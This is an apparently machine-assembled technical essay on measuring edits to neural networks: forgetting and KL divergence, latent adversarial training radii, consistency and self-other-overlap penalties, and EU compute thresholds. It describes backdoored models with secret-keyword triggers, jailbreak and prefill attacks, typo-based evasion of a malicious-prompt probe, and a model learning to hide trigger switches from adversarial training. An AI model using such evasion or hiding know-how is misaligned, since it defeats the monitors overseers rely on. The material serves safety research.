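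Shenfeld and colleagues compared RL, with and without a KL penalty, to three versions of SFT. One version taught the label 0 for all even digits and 1 for all odd ones, another used two labels for each parity, and the third used whichever correct labels kept the KL divergence smallest. Each method had about 500 runs, counting checkpoints saved during training. When they plotted forgetting against KL divergence on the digit pictures, RL and SFT fell on the same curve. The SFT version with the smallest divergence forgot even less than RL, so RL's advantage seems to come from staying close to the original outputs.

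The table shows R², the share of the variance in forgetting explained by a quadratic curve fitted to each measure. Forward KL averages over the original model's probabilities, as in the example above, and reverse KL averages over the fine-tuned model's. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute changes in probability. The spectral norm of a weight change is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector.

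| Measure of change | R² | Stays the same when hidden units are rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 0.96 | Yes |
| Reverse KL | 0.93 | Yes |
| Total variation | 0.80 | Yes |
| Output probabilities, L2 | 0.56 | Yes |
| Weights, Fisher-weighted L2 | 0.58 | Yes |
| Weights, spectral norm | 0.58 | No |
| Weights, L1 | 0.34 | No |
| Activations, L2 | 0.55 | No |
| Activations, L1 | 0.52 | No |

In the language models, forward KL explained 71 per cent of the variance. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the lower figure to noise in their estimates of KL and accuracy.

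Independence from coordinates doesn't explain this ranking. The L2 distance between output probabilities did about as well as the L2 distance between activations, although only the latter depends on internal coordinates. Forward KL is more sensitive than L2 to differences between very low probabilities. Lowering an answer's probability from 0.2 to 0.0001 instead of 0.01 barely changes the L2 distance, but it raises the logarithm of the ratio, which forward KL uses, from 3.0 to 7.6.

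A comparison of activations that ignores rotations distinguished RL from SFT more clearly than the raw distances did. On Wikipedia paragraphs, a version of CKA restricted to nearest neighbors gave a similarity to the original model of 0.94 after RL and 0.56 after SFT. This compares only two training methods, so it doesn't show how well the measure would predict forgetting across many runs.

### Why Fisher weighting did not help more

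The Fisher-weighted distance accounts for how much each weight affects the output, yet it only tied with the spectral norm. The experiment doesn't show why, but there are several possible reasons.

The Fisher metric approximates the KL divergence well only for small changes, and forgetting often involves large ones. Suppose fine-tuning lowers the probability of a correct answer from 0.99 to 0.01. The log odds fall by 9.19, and the Fisher metric at the starting point, in log-odds coordinates, is 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099. The small-change approximation gives a KL divergence of ½ × 0.0099 × 9.19² ≈ 0.42, but the true value is 4.50.

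Störk (2026), in *Interference and Retention in Continual Learning*, gives an exact version for steps of any size. If the old task's loss has zero gradient at the starting weights, a weight change Δ raises that loss by

½Δ'H̄Δ

where H̄ is a weighted average of the loss's Hessian along the straight line from the old weights to the new ones. Using only the curvature at the start gave predictions whose correlation with actual forgetting fell to about 0.4 in deep networks.

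Approximating the Fisher matrix could also matter. If Shenfeld and colleagues kept only its diagonal, as is common in elastic weight consolidation, their measure missed cases in which changes to several weights cancel or reinforce one another.

Shenfeld and colleagues also used different data for the two measures, computing the Fisher matrix on clothing pictures and the KL divergence on digit pictures. In theory the clothing pictures should be the better choice, because they belong to the task that the network may forget. The choice of data therefore seems a less likely explanation than step size or approximation, but the experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

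Fisher information was more useful in *MixSD* (2026), which examined about 40 checkpoints for each of three language-model sizes. The squared length of the weight change correlated only weakly with forgetting, at 0.34, 0.02 and 0.10. A ratio measuring how strongly an update concentrates on the weights that a diagonal Fisher matrix identifies as sensitive had correlations of 0.56, 0.82 and 0.57. A ratio of 1 means there is no such concentration. This measure still depends on coordinates, because rescaling the weights changes which updates count as evenly spread.

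Weight distance can be informative when the differences are extreme. In *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) compared RL with a method that tries random changes to all the weights at once. After 500 steps, the random-change method had moved the weights about 1,000 times as far as RL had, and its accuracy on an older task had dropped by about 10 per cent, while RL's stayed stable. Small differences are much weaker evidence. *RAFT* (2026) cites a relative weight distance of 0.0458, compared with 0.0524 for ordinary SFT, as evidence that its method forgets less. The *MixSD* correlations suggest that a gap of this size means little without the benchmark scores that *RAFT* also reports.

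### Sparse updates and number formats

Another possible measure is *sparsity*, the share of weights that training leaves unchanged. Earlier work had found that RL changes few weights and SFT changes most, which might have explained why RL forgets less. But Shenfeld and colleagues found that the sparsity came from bfloat16, a 16-bit number format. When they repeated the training in the more precise float32, the models performed identically and the sparsity disappeared.

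bfloat16 stores only seven binary digits after the leading one, so the gaps between neighboring numbers grow with the size of the numbers, as *The Path Not Taken* (2025) explains. Near 0.02 the gap is about 0.00012, while near 0.0001 it is about 0.0000005. A typical learning rate for RL is 0.000003, according to *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026), and a step of Adam has roughly that size. Rounding therefore erases a single step at a weight of 0.02 but not at a weight of 0.0001. If the training program also keeps a float32 copy of the weights, small steps can accumulate there. Near 0.02, about 20 steps in the same direction are enough to change the rounded value.

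Sparsity therefore depends on coordinates as well as on the number format. Multiplying a weight of 0.0001 by 200, and dividing the weight it pairs with by 200, can leave the network's function unchanged. But Adam's next step on the larger weight is about the same size as before, so rounding now erases that step.

The number of unchanged weights also depends on how researchers count them. Abdi and colleagues treat a weight as unchanged if it moves by less than 0.000001. For weights near 0.0001, some changes that bfloat16 records fall below this threshold. *The Path Not Taken* uses a test that allows for the uneven gaps between bfloat16 values. By that test, one SFT run left 2.8 per cent of the weights unchanged and an RL run left 36.3 per cent. RL leaves more stored values unchanged, but the float32 result shows that its performance doesn't depend on this.

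### Later tests of KL divergence

Chen, Razin and colleagues (*Retaining by Doing*, 2026) also found that RL causes less forgetting than SFT, but KL divergence predicted forgetting less well in their language models. They trained two small models on instruction following, general knowledge or arithmetic puzzles, using RL and two kinds of SFT. Across the 18 combinations of model, task and method, the correlation between KL divergence and the drop in performance on other tasks was 0.52.

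Part of this weakness comes from combining the training tasks. Chen and colleagues measured each KL divergence on the task used for training, and the puzzles gave much larger values for every method. For the Qwen model, RL on the puzzles produced a divergence of 34.9 and a drop of only 0.9 percentage points, while SFT on the model's own correct answers to the knowledge questions produced a divergence of 3.0 and a drop of 14.0 points. Within a single training task, the correlations calculated from their figures are 0.75 for instruction following and 0.90 for each of the other two tasks.

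Even these correlations mostly reflect the difference between RL, which had a small divergence and little forgetting, and SFT, which had more of both. Between the two kinds of SFT, the one with the larger divergence had less forgetting in four of six comparisons.

In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026) found even less consistency when they taught models new facts from documents. The table gives the correlation between KL divergence on the training documents and forgetting on two benchmarks.

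| Model and documents | Instruction following | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, news | 0.22 | 0.54 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, biomedical | −0.54 | 0.39 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, news | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, biomedical | −0.55 | −0.40 |

Each correlation comes from only six fine-tuned models, so it would have to exceed about 0.81 in absolute value to be statistically significant at the 5 per cent level, and none does. The biomedical documents also caused less forgetting, which left less variation to predict. The results therefore neither confirm nor refute the relationship in this setting.

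Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) report a more direct counterexample in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B on science questions with SFT, then trained the result further with RL. The RL model kept more of its old skills than the SFT model, even though its outputs on the old tasks had a larger KL divergence from the original model's. It also kept about 68 per cent of the attention heads that mattered in the original model, compared with 52 per cent for SFT. This is a single model, but the result makes sense because a model can phrase its answers differently, and so have a large KL divergence, without losing accuracy.

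Other studies suggest that the amount of forgetting at a given KL divergence varies between models. In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), safety and helpfulness scores fell as the divergence grew, but fell less in larger models. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) found that RL alone did not prevent forgetting in robot-control models. Preventing it also required a large pretrained model and low-rank adapters.

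Some papers already rely on the relationship between KL divergence and forgetting. *GFT* (2026) uses KL divergence on the training data as a stand-in for forgetting. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) explicitly assumes the relationship, but only for models that do equally well on the new task. The evidence supports this narrower use better, particularly for comparing RL with SFT on one task.

### How far a typo moves an activation

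Activation distances are hard to interpret without knowing how much activations vary in ordinary use. *Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026) measured how activations change when a typo replaces one letter with its neighbor on the keyboard, using 100 prompts and four depths in each of three language models. At the token containing the typo, the activation rotated by 43 to 56 degrees on average, depending on the model and layer, while its length barely changed.

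If an activation of length R rotates by an angle θ without changing length, it moves a distance of 2R sin(θ/2). The average typo therefore moves the activation by about 73 to 94 per cent of its length. Limiting the distance to half the activation's length would rule out this change at that token, although most readers would hardly notice the typo.

The choice of coordinates can't explain this result in the Llama and Qwen models, because they use RMSNorm and angles in their residual streams don't depend on that choice. A typo puts a different token into the model, so some movement at that position is unavoidable. Ten tokens later, the rotation was below 15 per cent of its size at the typo. At the end of a prompt, a typo ten tokens earlier caused a rotation of 4.7 degrees in Llama, compared with 34.6 degrees between unrelated prompts. Replacing the final question mark with a slash caused a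 rotation of 26.4 degrees.

David and colleagues also compared the models' responses to clean prompts and to misspelled versions with either about three small errors or a typo in every second word. Another language model judged that the models had interpreted the request the same way in 94.6 per cent of pairs, and that the responses were equivalent in 76.6 per cent. With about three errors, the responses were equivalent in 82 to 96 per cent of pairs, depending on the model and type of prompt.

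An activation distance is easier to interpret alongside the ordinary variation at the same layer and token position. Averaging over a long prompt can hide a large change at one token, and measuring only the last token can almost completely miss the effect of an early typo.

A shift in activations that barely affects a model's response can still affect a probe added to monitor the model. David and colleagues trained a probe to detect malicious prompts from the activation at the end of the user's message. At a threshold that flagged 1 per cent of harmless prompts, the probe caught 97.4 per cent of clean malicious prompts but only 85.4 per cent of those with about three spelling errors. When they added fixed text after the message and trained the probe on the activation at the end of that text, it caught 98.7 per cent of the misspelled malicious prompts.

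### The choice of inputs

KL divergence doesn't depend on internal coordinates, and it works for changes of any size. *Forgetting is Everywhere* (2025) defines forgetting in terms of changes in a model's predictions and excludes internal changes that never affect behaviour. Under this definition, a change of coordinates that preserves the model's function causes no forgetting.

A KL divergence between two models, like a Fisher length, depends on the choice of inputs. Störk shows that the old task's inputs would be ideal for measuring forgetting. If the original model's probabilities match the old task's data, the forward KL divergence on those inputs equals the increase in average loss on that task. This is also a reason to prefer forward KL to reverse KL.

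A language model has too many old tasks to list, so Shenfeld and colleagues measure the divergence on the new task. This works only if changes on the new task tend to come with changes elsewhere. In ParityMNIST, the extra input indicates the task, so a network could in principle change its answers for digits but not for clothing, which would give a large KL divergence on digits and no forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues nevertheless found a strong relationship between divergence and forgetting, but they say its mechanism is still unknown.

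*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) analyzes a simplified model in which old and new behavior are two overlapping bell curves. When training uses an RL-like objective whose target includes the old behavior, the training's pull on the old curve shrinks exponentially with the square of the distance between the curves. The same change in new behavior can therefore disturb old behavior by very different amounts, depending on how much the two overlap. A KL divergence measured only on the new task doesn't include that overlap.

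The average can also hide a rare but large change. Suppose fine-tuning alters a model's behaviour only when a prompt contains a particular phrase, found in one of every 10,000 prompts. If the KL divergence is 5 on those prompts and zero on all others, the average is 0.0005. A test on 1,000 ordinary prompts would probably include none with the phrase, so the measured average would be exactly zero.

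## How do safety methods limit the size of an edit?

A model can behave well on ordinary prompts but badly on a rare one that testers never try. *Latent adversarial training* (LAT) tries to provoke the bad behavior by editing activations directly, so nobody has to find the prompt that triggers it. Jermyn proposed the method for AI safety in *Latent Adversarial Training*, posted on the Alignment Forum, a research website, in June 2022. In the proposal, a search program called the Surgeon edits the activations of the model in training, called the Agent, to make it perform as badly as possible. Training then adjusts the Agent to behave well despite the edits.

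### The Surgeon's budget

A Surgeon with no limits can always make the Agent fail. For example, if a language model is being trained not to write the word "kill", the Surgeon can push the last layer's activations toward that word. Jermyn therefore suggested keeping the Surgeon out of the last few layers, letting it change at most about 10 per cent of the activations in a layer, and limiting the size of each change. Jermyn expected experiments on small models to show how tight these limits should be, because it is easy to notice when they are so loose that the Agent always fails.

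A commenter on *Latent Adversarial Training* objected to limiting the size of each change. Suppose the Agent misbehaves only when its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published as a factoring challenge. One of the Agent's units might stay near zero on all other inputs and become very large when the factors appear. A Surgeon that can change each unit only slightly can't imitate this trigger directly. It would have to find small changes to the many units that feed into this one, which might be as hard as factoring the number.

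The commenter proposed a limit on the total size of the Surgeon's edit, which would allow a few large changes or many small ones. The limit could apply to the edit's L1 norm (the sum of the absolute changes) or its L2 norm, and changes in later layers could count more toward the limit. Suppose a layer has 10,000 units and the trigger unit has to rise by 100.

| Limit | Can the trigger unit rise by 100? | Units that can rise by 1 together |
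|---|---|---|
| At most 1 per unit | No | 10,000 |
| L1 norm at most 100 | Yes | 100 |
| L2 norm at most 100 | Yes | 10,000 |

An L2 budget large enough to reach the trigger also allows every edit that the cap allows. The L1 budget limits edits spread over many units more tightly.

These answers depend on the trigger unit's scale. If the unit is a ReLU, we can divide its incoming weights by 100 and multiply its outgoing weights by 100. It then has to rise by only 1, which the cap allows. The opposite rescaling requires a rise of 10,000, which neither budget allows.

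A reply suggested deriving the cap from the Agent's weights. If the inputs and weights are about 1 in size, a layer of N units can multiply activations by at most N, so d layers can multiply them by at most Nᵈ. With 4,096 units and 32 layers, this is more than 10¹¹⁵, too large to restrict anything. The reply also offered a tighter estimate, the product of the layers' largest eigenvalues. A layer's largest singular value does bound how much it can multiply activations, but its largest eigenvalue can understate this. For example, the matrix with rows (0, 10) and (0, 0) has only zero eigenvalues, yet it turns (0, 1) into (10, 0).

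A single bound for a whole layer still doesn't account for the different scales of its units. In the rescaled two-unit network, the largest singular value of the incoming weights rises from 1 to 10, so the cap becomes ten times as large for both units, even though the second unit's values are a tenth as large as before. Giving each unit its own cap avoids this. The cap can be the sum of the absolute values of the unit's incoming weights, each multiplied by the largest value its input can take. Rescaling a unit then multiplies its cap and any edit to it by the same factor. This cap lets the trigger unit reach any value that a real input could produce, but it also lets every other unit do so.

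Another commenter asked whether this training would push the Agent to hide its switches from the Surgeon instead of removing them. Someone agreed in reply that the pressure exists, but left open whether real robustness would be easier to learn than hiding the switches.

### What the radius stands for

Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, state the training problem as

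min over θ of Σᵢ max over ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε of L(g(f(xᵢ) + δᵢ), yᵢ)

Here f is the part of the network before the edited layer, g is the rest, θ contains the weights of both, and L is the loss on input xᵢ with desired output yᵢ. The inner maximization finds the most harmful edit δᵢ whose length is at most the radius ε. The outer minimization adjusts the weights to lower the loss under that edit. In practice, the search takes small steps that raise the loss and moves the edit back to the boundary whenever its length exceeds ε. Searching over activations also takes less computation than searching over the separate tokens of a prompt, according to *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026).

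Casper and colleagues use edits to activations to represent situations that developers failed to foresee, such as new *jailbreaks* (prompts that get around a model's refusals) and *trojans* (planted behaviors that a trigger activates). They don't expect a real attacker to edit activations. A larger radius ε is meant to cover larger departures from the training conditions, but the formula doesn't relate ε to any particular jailbreak or trigger. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that the radius is hard to interpret or to choose in a principled way.

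The talk *Generalized Adversarial Training and Testing* compares such tests to the factor of safety in construction, where engineers may design a building to hold five times its maximum load. Engineers can measure that load in tons, but applying a factor of five to activations would require knowing how far ordinary use moves them, measured in the same coordinates as the edit.

For a small radius ε, the edit that raises the loss most follows the gradient q of the loss with respect to the activation, and it raises the loss by about ε‖q‖. If a metric M measures the radius, the increase is about ε√(q'M⁻¹q). Suppose the Surgeon wants to raise the output of the two-unit network with an edit of Euclidean length at most 0.4. It can raise the output by 0.57 with the original readout (1, 1), and by 4.0 with the rescaled readout (0.1, 10), where almost all of the increase comes through the second unit.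 The same radius therefore allows an attack seven times as strong on a network that computes the same function.

LAT has nevertheless worked against some hidden triggers. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) tested a targeted version, which searches for perturbations that produce a particular kind of harmful answer, on five language models that gave harmful answers when a prompt contained a secret keyword. For one keyword, ordinary preference training without the keyword raised a harmlessness score from −12.9 to −8.7, and adding LAT raised it to 2.7.

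This is an easier problem than the RSA-2048 example. The Surgeon had examples of harmful text to aim for, and edits could produce such text without imitating the keyword. Casper and colleagues used untargeted edits and had mixed results removing trojans from a language model. LAT removed them better than edits to the input embeddings did on one dataset but worse on another, and some settings strengthened the trojans.

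### Two tests of the metric

Casper and colleagues note that limits on edits to pixels can treat every coordinate alike because pixels have similar ranges, but that hidden units may not. They therefore tried a normalized limit, which multiplies each coordinate of the edit by that unit's standard deviation σᵢ in the current batch of data. This amounts to measuring an edit d by

Σᵢ (dᵢ/σᵢ)²

which is Mahalanobis distance without the correlations between units. They also set a minimum size, so that the search could still move a unit that barely varied. Without it, a trigger unit that never fired in the batch could hardly move at all.

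They compared the two limits on an image classifier, a classifier that detects descriptions of injuries, and Llama-2-7B-chat. For each, they trained with several radii and plotted performance on clean data against robustness. They found no clear difference between the limits.

The comparison varied the radius for both metrics, so it mainly tests the shape of the permitted region, not its size. If the units in a layer have similar standard deviations, the two regions have nearly the same shape and their results should be similar. The comparison also used each network only in its original coordinates, so it doesn't show what would happen if the units were rescaled.

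Like the diagonal Fisher penalty, the normalized limit doesn't depend on the scale of ReLU hidden units, apart from the fixed minimum, but it does depend on rotations. In language models, Casper and colleagues edited the residual stream, so their normalized limit, unlike L2 length, depends on how the stream is rotated but not on its overall scale. They also tried editing queries, keys and values, where L2 length depends much more on the choice of coordinates, and consistently got better results from the residual stream. Many other differences between these activations could explain the better results.

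In a separate experiment on which layer to edit, Casper and colleagues set the radius to a fixed fraction of the activations' length to make the layers comparable. The injury classifier did best with edits at layer 3 of 24.

Sheshadri and colleagues tested a limit based on full whitening, which accounts for correlations between activations. They consider the usual spherical limit "arguably unnatural" because activations vary more in some directions than in others. They trained Llama-2-7B-chat to forget the Harry Potter books, and computed the whitening from activations on passages from the books and on versions of those passages with generic details. In the table, MMLU tests general knowledge. The other columns measure how much the model still reveals about the books when asked in Spanish, with a jailbreak or after reading a summary, so lower is better.

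| Setup | MMLU | Spanish | Jailbreak | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary limit: without LAT | 0.456 | 0.038 | 0.066 | 0.116 |
| Ordinary limit: with LAT | 0.439 | 0.012 | 0.034 | 0.039 |
| Whitened limit and adapters: without LAT | 0.432 | 0.043 | 0.052 | 0.130 |
| Whitened limit and adapters: with LAT | 0.440 | 0.035 | 0.050 | 0.119 |

With the ordinary limit, LAT reduced the three familiarity scores by 48 to 68 per cent but lowered MMLU by 0.017. In the whitened setup, it reduced them by only 4 to 19 per cent and raised MMLU by 0.008. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that the whitened setup gives weaker unlearning but a better trade-off with general performance.

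The metric may not have caused either difference, because the second setup also trained low-rank adapters. MMLU fell from 0.456 to 0.432 even without LAT, when there were no edits for the metric to limit. The two models trained with LAT have almost the same MMLU score, so the trade-off looks better only when each is compared with its own baseline. Isolating the metric's effect would require changing the metric and retuning the radius while keeping everything else fixed.

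### Radii in later work

More recent papers mostly keep the L2 limit, which *Same Question, Different Words* describes as the usual choice. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) uses a radius of 6 at the embedding and at layers 8, 16 and 24. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) uses a radius of 2 at four depths in each of three models from different developers. *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* (2025) adds normalized random perturbations to the activations instead of searching for a perturbation.

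The relative size of an edit with a radius of 2 depends on the scale of the activations. An activation with 4,096 entries whose typical size is 1 has a length of 64, so the radius is 3 per cent of that length. If the typical size is 0.1, the radius is 31 per cent of the length. The same model can be rewritten to have either scale, and activation lengths also differ between layers. In another unlearning experiment, Sheshadri and colleagues had to use a smaller radius at an earlier layer because larger edits prevented the model from unlearning.

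The maximum size of an edit also depends on whether the limit applies to each token or to the whole prompt. A limit of 2 on the length of the edit at each of 100 tokens allows a combined length of 20. If the limit of 2 applies to the combined length instead, an edit spread evenly over those tokens can have a length of only 0.2 at each one.

The search may also stop before it reaches the radius. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* uses eight search steps with a learning rate of 0.001. If the search starts from zero and its steps resemble Adam's, each coordinate moves by at most about 0.008, so an edit across 4,096 coordinates has a length of at most about 0.5 per token. A radius of 2 applied to each token separately would then have no effect, and the number and size of the steps would limit the attack's strength.

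### Penalties that pull activations together

Instead of searching for harmful edits, some methods penalize differences between a model's activations on two related prompts. Activation consistency training, which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, compares a clean prompt with a wrapped one. The wrapped prompt adds a jailbreak, or a user's opinion that might lead the model to agree with a wrong answer (*sycophancy*). The penalty is

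average over tokens and layers of ‖h_θ(wrapped) − h_init(clean)‖²

where h_init comes from the model's weights before training and stays fixed. The average covers only the tokens at the end that both prompts share, because training on all positions was unstable.

Before training, the researchers tested the idea by copying activations from clean prompts into wrapped ones. In Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, this raised the share of answers that avoided sycophancy from 49 to 86 per cent. Copying them at a single layer raised it to only 65 per cent. Training with the penalty then reduced sycophancy about as much as training on the model's own clean answers, but it reduced jailbreaks less.

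The researchers found that a penalty weight of 0.0001 worked well across model sizes, but the appropriate weight still depends on the scale of the residual stream. In a rewritten model with a stream ten times as large, the corresponding differences give a penalty 100 times as large.

*Self-other overlap* uses a similar penalty to reduce deception. In *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024) paired prompts about the model itself with the same prompts about a character called Bob. They penalized the mean squared difference between the two prompts' attention outputs at one layer. In the test scenario, a burglar asks the model which room holds an expensive object that both are trying to steal.

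| Model | Deceptive answers before | Deceptive answers after | MLP difference before | MLP difference after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 73.6% | 17.3% | 0.107 | 0.078 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 100% | 9.4% | 0.527 | 0.527 |
| CalmeRys 78B | 100% | 2.7% | 0.593 | 0.315 |

The last two columns give the mean squared difference across the MLP layers, which the training didn't penalize directly. In Gemma, deception fell sharply while this difference stayed the same. The difference across Gemma's attention layers fell from 11 to 7.67. The raw values are hard to compare, since even a single model has values as far apart as 0.527 and 11.

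The models could still distinguish themselves from Bob. When asked where Bob believed an object was, two models kept perfect accuracy and the largest scored 95.2 per cent. The training generalized less reliably in the smallest model, which was still deceptive in 99.7 per cent of cases in a treasure-hunt scenario.

### Lowering a penalty without changing the function

Let a(x) be an activation and W the readout that follows it, and let the penalty be the average of ‖a(x) − a(x')‖² over pairs of prompts. As before, multiplying the activation by a positive number c and dividing W by c leaves the output unchanged, but the penalty becomes

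‖ca(x) − ca(x')‖² = c²‖a(x) − a(x')‖²

Multiplying the activations by c = 0.1 lowers the squared-distance penalty by 99 per cent, and a small enough c brings it as close to zero as we like. In the original two-unit network, the inputs (1, 2) and (1.5, 2) give activations that differ by 0.5, so the penalty is 0.25. Dividing both units by 10 and multiplying the readout by 10 lowers the penalty to 0.0025, but the outputs are still 3 and 3.5.

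Activation consistency training is less exposed to this collapse because it keeps the clean activation fixed. As the wrapped activation shrinks toward zero, its distance from the clean one approaches the clean one's full length. A little shrinking can still lower the penalty. If the two activations have equal lengths L and a cosine of 0.9, shrinking the wrapped one by 10 per cent lowers the penalty from 0.20L² to 0.19L². A fixed target also has the opposite weakness, because rotating the trained model's residual stream raises the penalty without changing any output.

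Applying the penalty to the normalized activation keeps training from lowering it by shrinking the residual stream, because RMSNorm gives the same result for h and ch (c > 0), apart from the effect of its small constant. The penalty has to use the activation from before the learned gain. Otherwise, training could lower the penalty by shrinking the gain and enlarging the next weight matrix to compensate. Penalizing the activation before normalization makes shrinking easier, because normalization then removes the stream's scale before later layers use it.

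Self-other overlap has no fixed target because both activations come from the model being trained, so shrinking both lowers the penalty. Shrinking the whole residual stream would avoid changing the function. However, Carauleanu and colleagues trained adapters only on the query and value matrices, and these adapters can't rescale the whole stream. Shrinking only an attention output usually changes its share of the stream, and therefore the function. Gemma 2 is an exception because it normalizes each attention output before adding it to the stream. In Gemma 2, smaller value vectors lower the penalty with almost no effect on the function, although a low-rank adapter can only approximate a uniform shrinkage.

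Function-preserving rescaling leaves every answer unchanged, so it can't explain the reduction in deceptive answers. It could only make the internal difference look smaller than it is. Comparing that difference with the activations' length would reveal whether the activations had shrunk uniformly.

A cosine loss is also unaffected by uniform shrinkage, but it changes when units are scaled by different factors. For the two inputs above, the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine) is 0.016. Dividing only the first unit's activation by 10, and multiplying its readout weight by 10, lowers the distance to 0.0003. The activations' average length barely changes, so checking it would not reveal the rescaling. In the residual stream of an RMSNorm model, the weights can't compensate for this kind of scaling, so a cosine loss there doesn't depend on the coordinates.

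*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) applies a cosine loss to SwiGLU channels, each of which can have its own scale. It keeps the MLP weights frozen, so training can't rescale the channels. It also tries a penalty on the differences between attention weights. Function-preserving changes to queries and keys don't change these weights, so this penalty doesn't depend on the coordinates.

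Whether a method depended on coordinates didn't determine whether it worked. Gautam and colleagues tested models that show distress after users repeatedly reject their answers. Training on outputs nearly eliminated the problem, but all three internal penalties made it worse, including the one on attention weights. The internal penalties also failed against *prefill attacks*, in which an attacker writes the beginning of the model's answer. These transformers process each token without seeing later ones, so the activations on the original prompt are the same with or without the attack, and a penalty on them is zero however much the answer changes.

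Rescaling can weaken LAT as well, but in the opposite direction. If activations become c times as large and the later weights compensate, an edit δ has the effect that δ/c had before:

g((cf(x) + δ)/c) = g(f(x) + δ/c)

When the activations are scaled up by c = 10, a radius of 2 gives the Surgeon only as much power as a radius of 0.2 did before. Training against a fixed radius therefore rewards larger activations, while the overlap penalty rewards smaller ones. Setting the radius as a fraction of the activations' current length removes the reward for enlarging them uniformly. Freezing all the weights before the edited layer also prevents this enlargement.

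### A legal threshold based on compute

Guidelines for the European Union's AI Act measure a modification to a model by the compute used to make it, rather than by the change in weights or activations. The Act places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, so regulators have to decide when a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider too. Under the 2025 guidelines, a company becomes a provider when its modification uses more than one-third as much compute as the original model's training, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

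The law firm Freshfields explains that the legal test for whether a modifier becomes a provider is whether they significantly change the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and that exceeding the compute threshold counts as such a change. If the original compute is unknown and can't be estimated, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) adds that the threshold doesn't apply to the original provider's own further training. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) reports that few current modifications are likely to reach the threshold.

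A training run of fixed length uses the same number of operations on a model and on its rescaled copy, so compute does not depend on coordinates. But equal compute can produce different changes. When Kim gave a model and its rescaled copy the same further training, the copy ended up worse at predicting text than the original.

A small amount of compute can also have a large effect. Training takes roughly six operations per weight per token. For a model with 8 billion weights and 15 trillion training tokens, one-third of the original compute is about 2.4 × 10²³ operations. Fine-tuning all its weights on 10 million tokens takes about 4.8 × 10¹⁷, which is 500,000 times less. Sheshadri and colleagues used far less data than this to restore knowledge about biology and cybersecurity that models had unlearned, training for at most 20 steps on a single batch of two examples. On average, this closed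 74.7 per cent of the gap to the original model's performance, or 59.9 per cent if the unlearning had included latent adversarial training (LAT).

A response to the consultation on the guidelines, filed in the German parliament's lobby register as *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2506230035*, welcomes the EU AI Office's acknowledgement that compute is an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities. It accepts that compute provides legal certainty in the near term but prefers tests that measure a model's capabilities directly.

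## Can a limit on edit size be made invariant and still serve oversight?

Several of the metrics described above give an edit the same length in every coordinate system, so an invariant limit is easy to define. Whether such a limit helps people oversee a model depends on what they use it for.

One use of a limit on edit size is *protection*, which means keeping an approved edit from disturbing a model's other behavior. For example, an engineer may have approved an edit that makes the model flatter its users less. For this use, the limit should be tighter for edits with more side effects.

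Another use is *search*, in which a tester looks for edits that bring out hidden bad behavior. The limit has to exclude edits that write a bad answer into the last layer, but allow edits that switch on something the model already contains.

A company or regulator can also use a limit on edit size to decide when a modified model has changed so much that its old safety tests no longer count and it needs retesting. Dangerous modifications should exceed this limit, but expressing the same model in different coordinates should not.

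### Six candidates

| Measure | Coordinate changes it survives | Choice that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Length relative to the activation | Rotations and one common scale | Layer, token position and percentage |
| Euclidean length in canonical coordinates | Those that the convention removes | The convention |
| Mahalanobis distance | Any invertible linear map | Dataset, and how to treat directions without variance |
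| Pullback Fisher length, averaged over reference inputs | Any invertible linear map | Reference inputs, their weights and the outputs to measure |
| KL divergence on reference inputs | Any rewriting that preserves the outputs | Reference inputs, direction of the divergence, average or maximum |
| Distance between orbits | Those that define the orbit | Which changes to include, and which points on the orbits to compare |

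*Canonical coordinates* are a standard form in which we rewrite every model before measuring anything. Balancing paired weights is one possible convention for this form. Suppose a network outputs ReLU(x₁) + 4ReLU(x₂). Edit A raises the output by 1 through the first hidden unit, and edit B raises it by 2 through the second.

| Convention for each unit | Readout | Length of A | Length of B |
|---|---|---|---|
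| Incoming weight is 1 | (1, 4) | 1 | 0.5 |
| Incoming and outgoing weights are equal | (1, 2) | 1 | 1 |
| Outgoing weight is 1 | (1, 1) | 1 | 2 |

Each convention gives the same lengths for every rescaled copy of the network, but the three disagree about which edit is smaller.

The choice of coordinates also affects rules that freeze important weights during fine-tuning. *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (2026) compares freezing individual weights with freezing combinations of weights chosen using activations on safety examples. At a protection level of 10 per cent, the frozen combinations involved 99.9 per cent of the individual weights, yet 98.2 per cent of the weights could still change. The same rule therefore forbids very different updates depending on whether it is applied to individual weights or to combinations.

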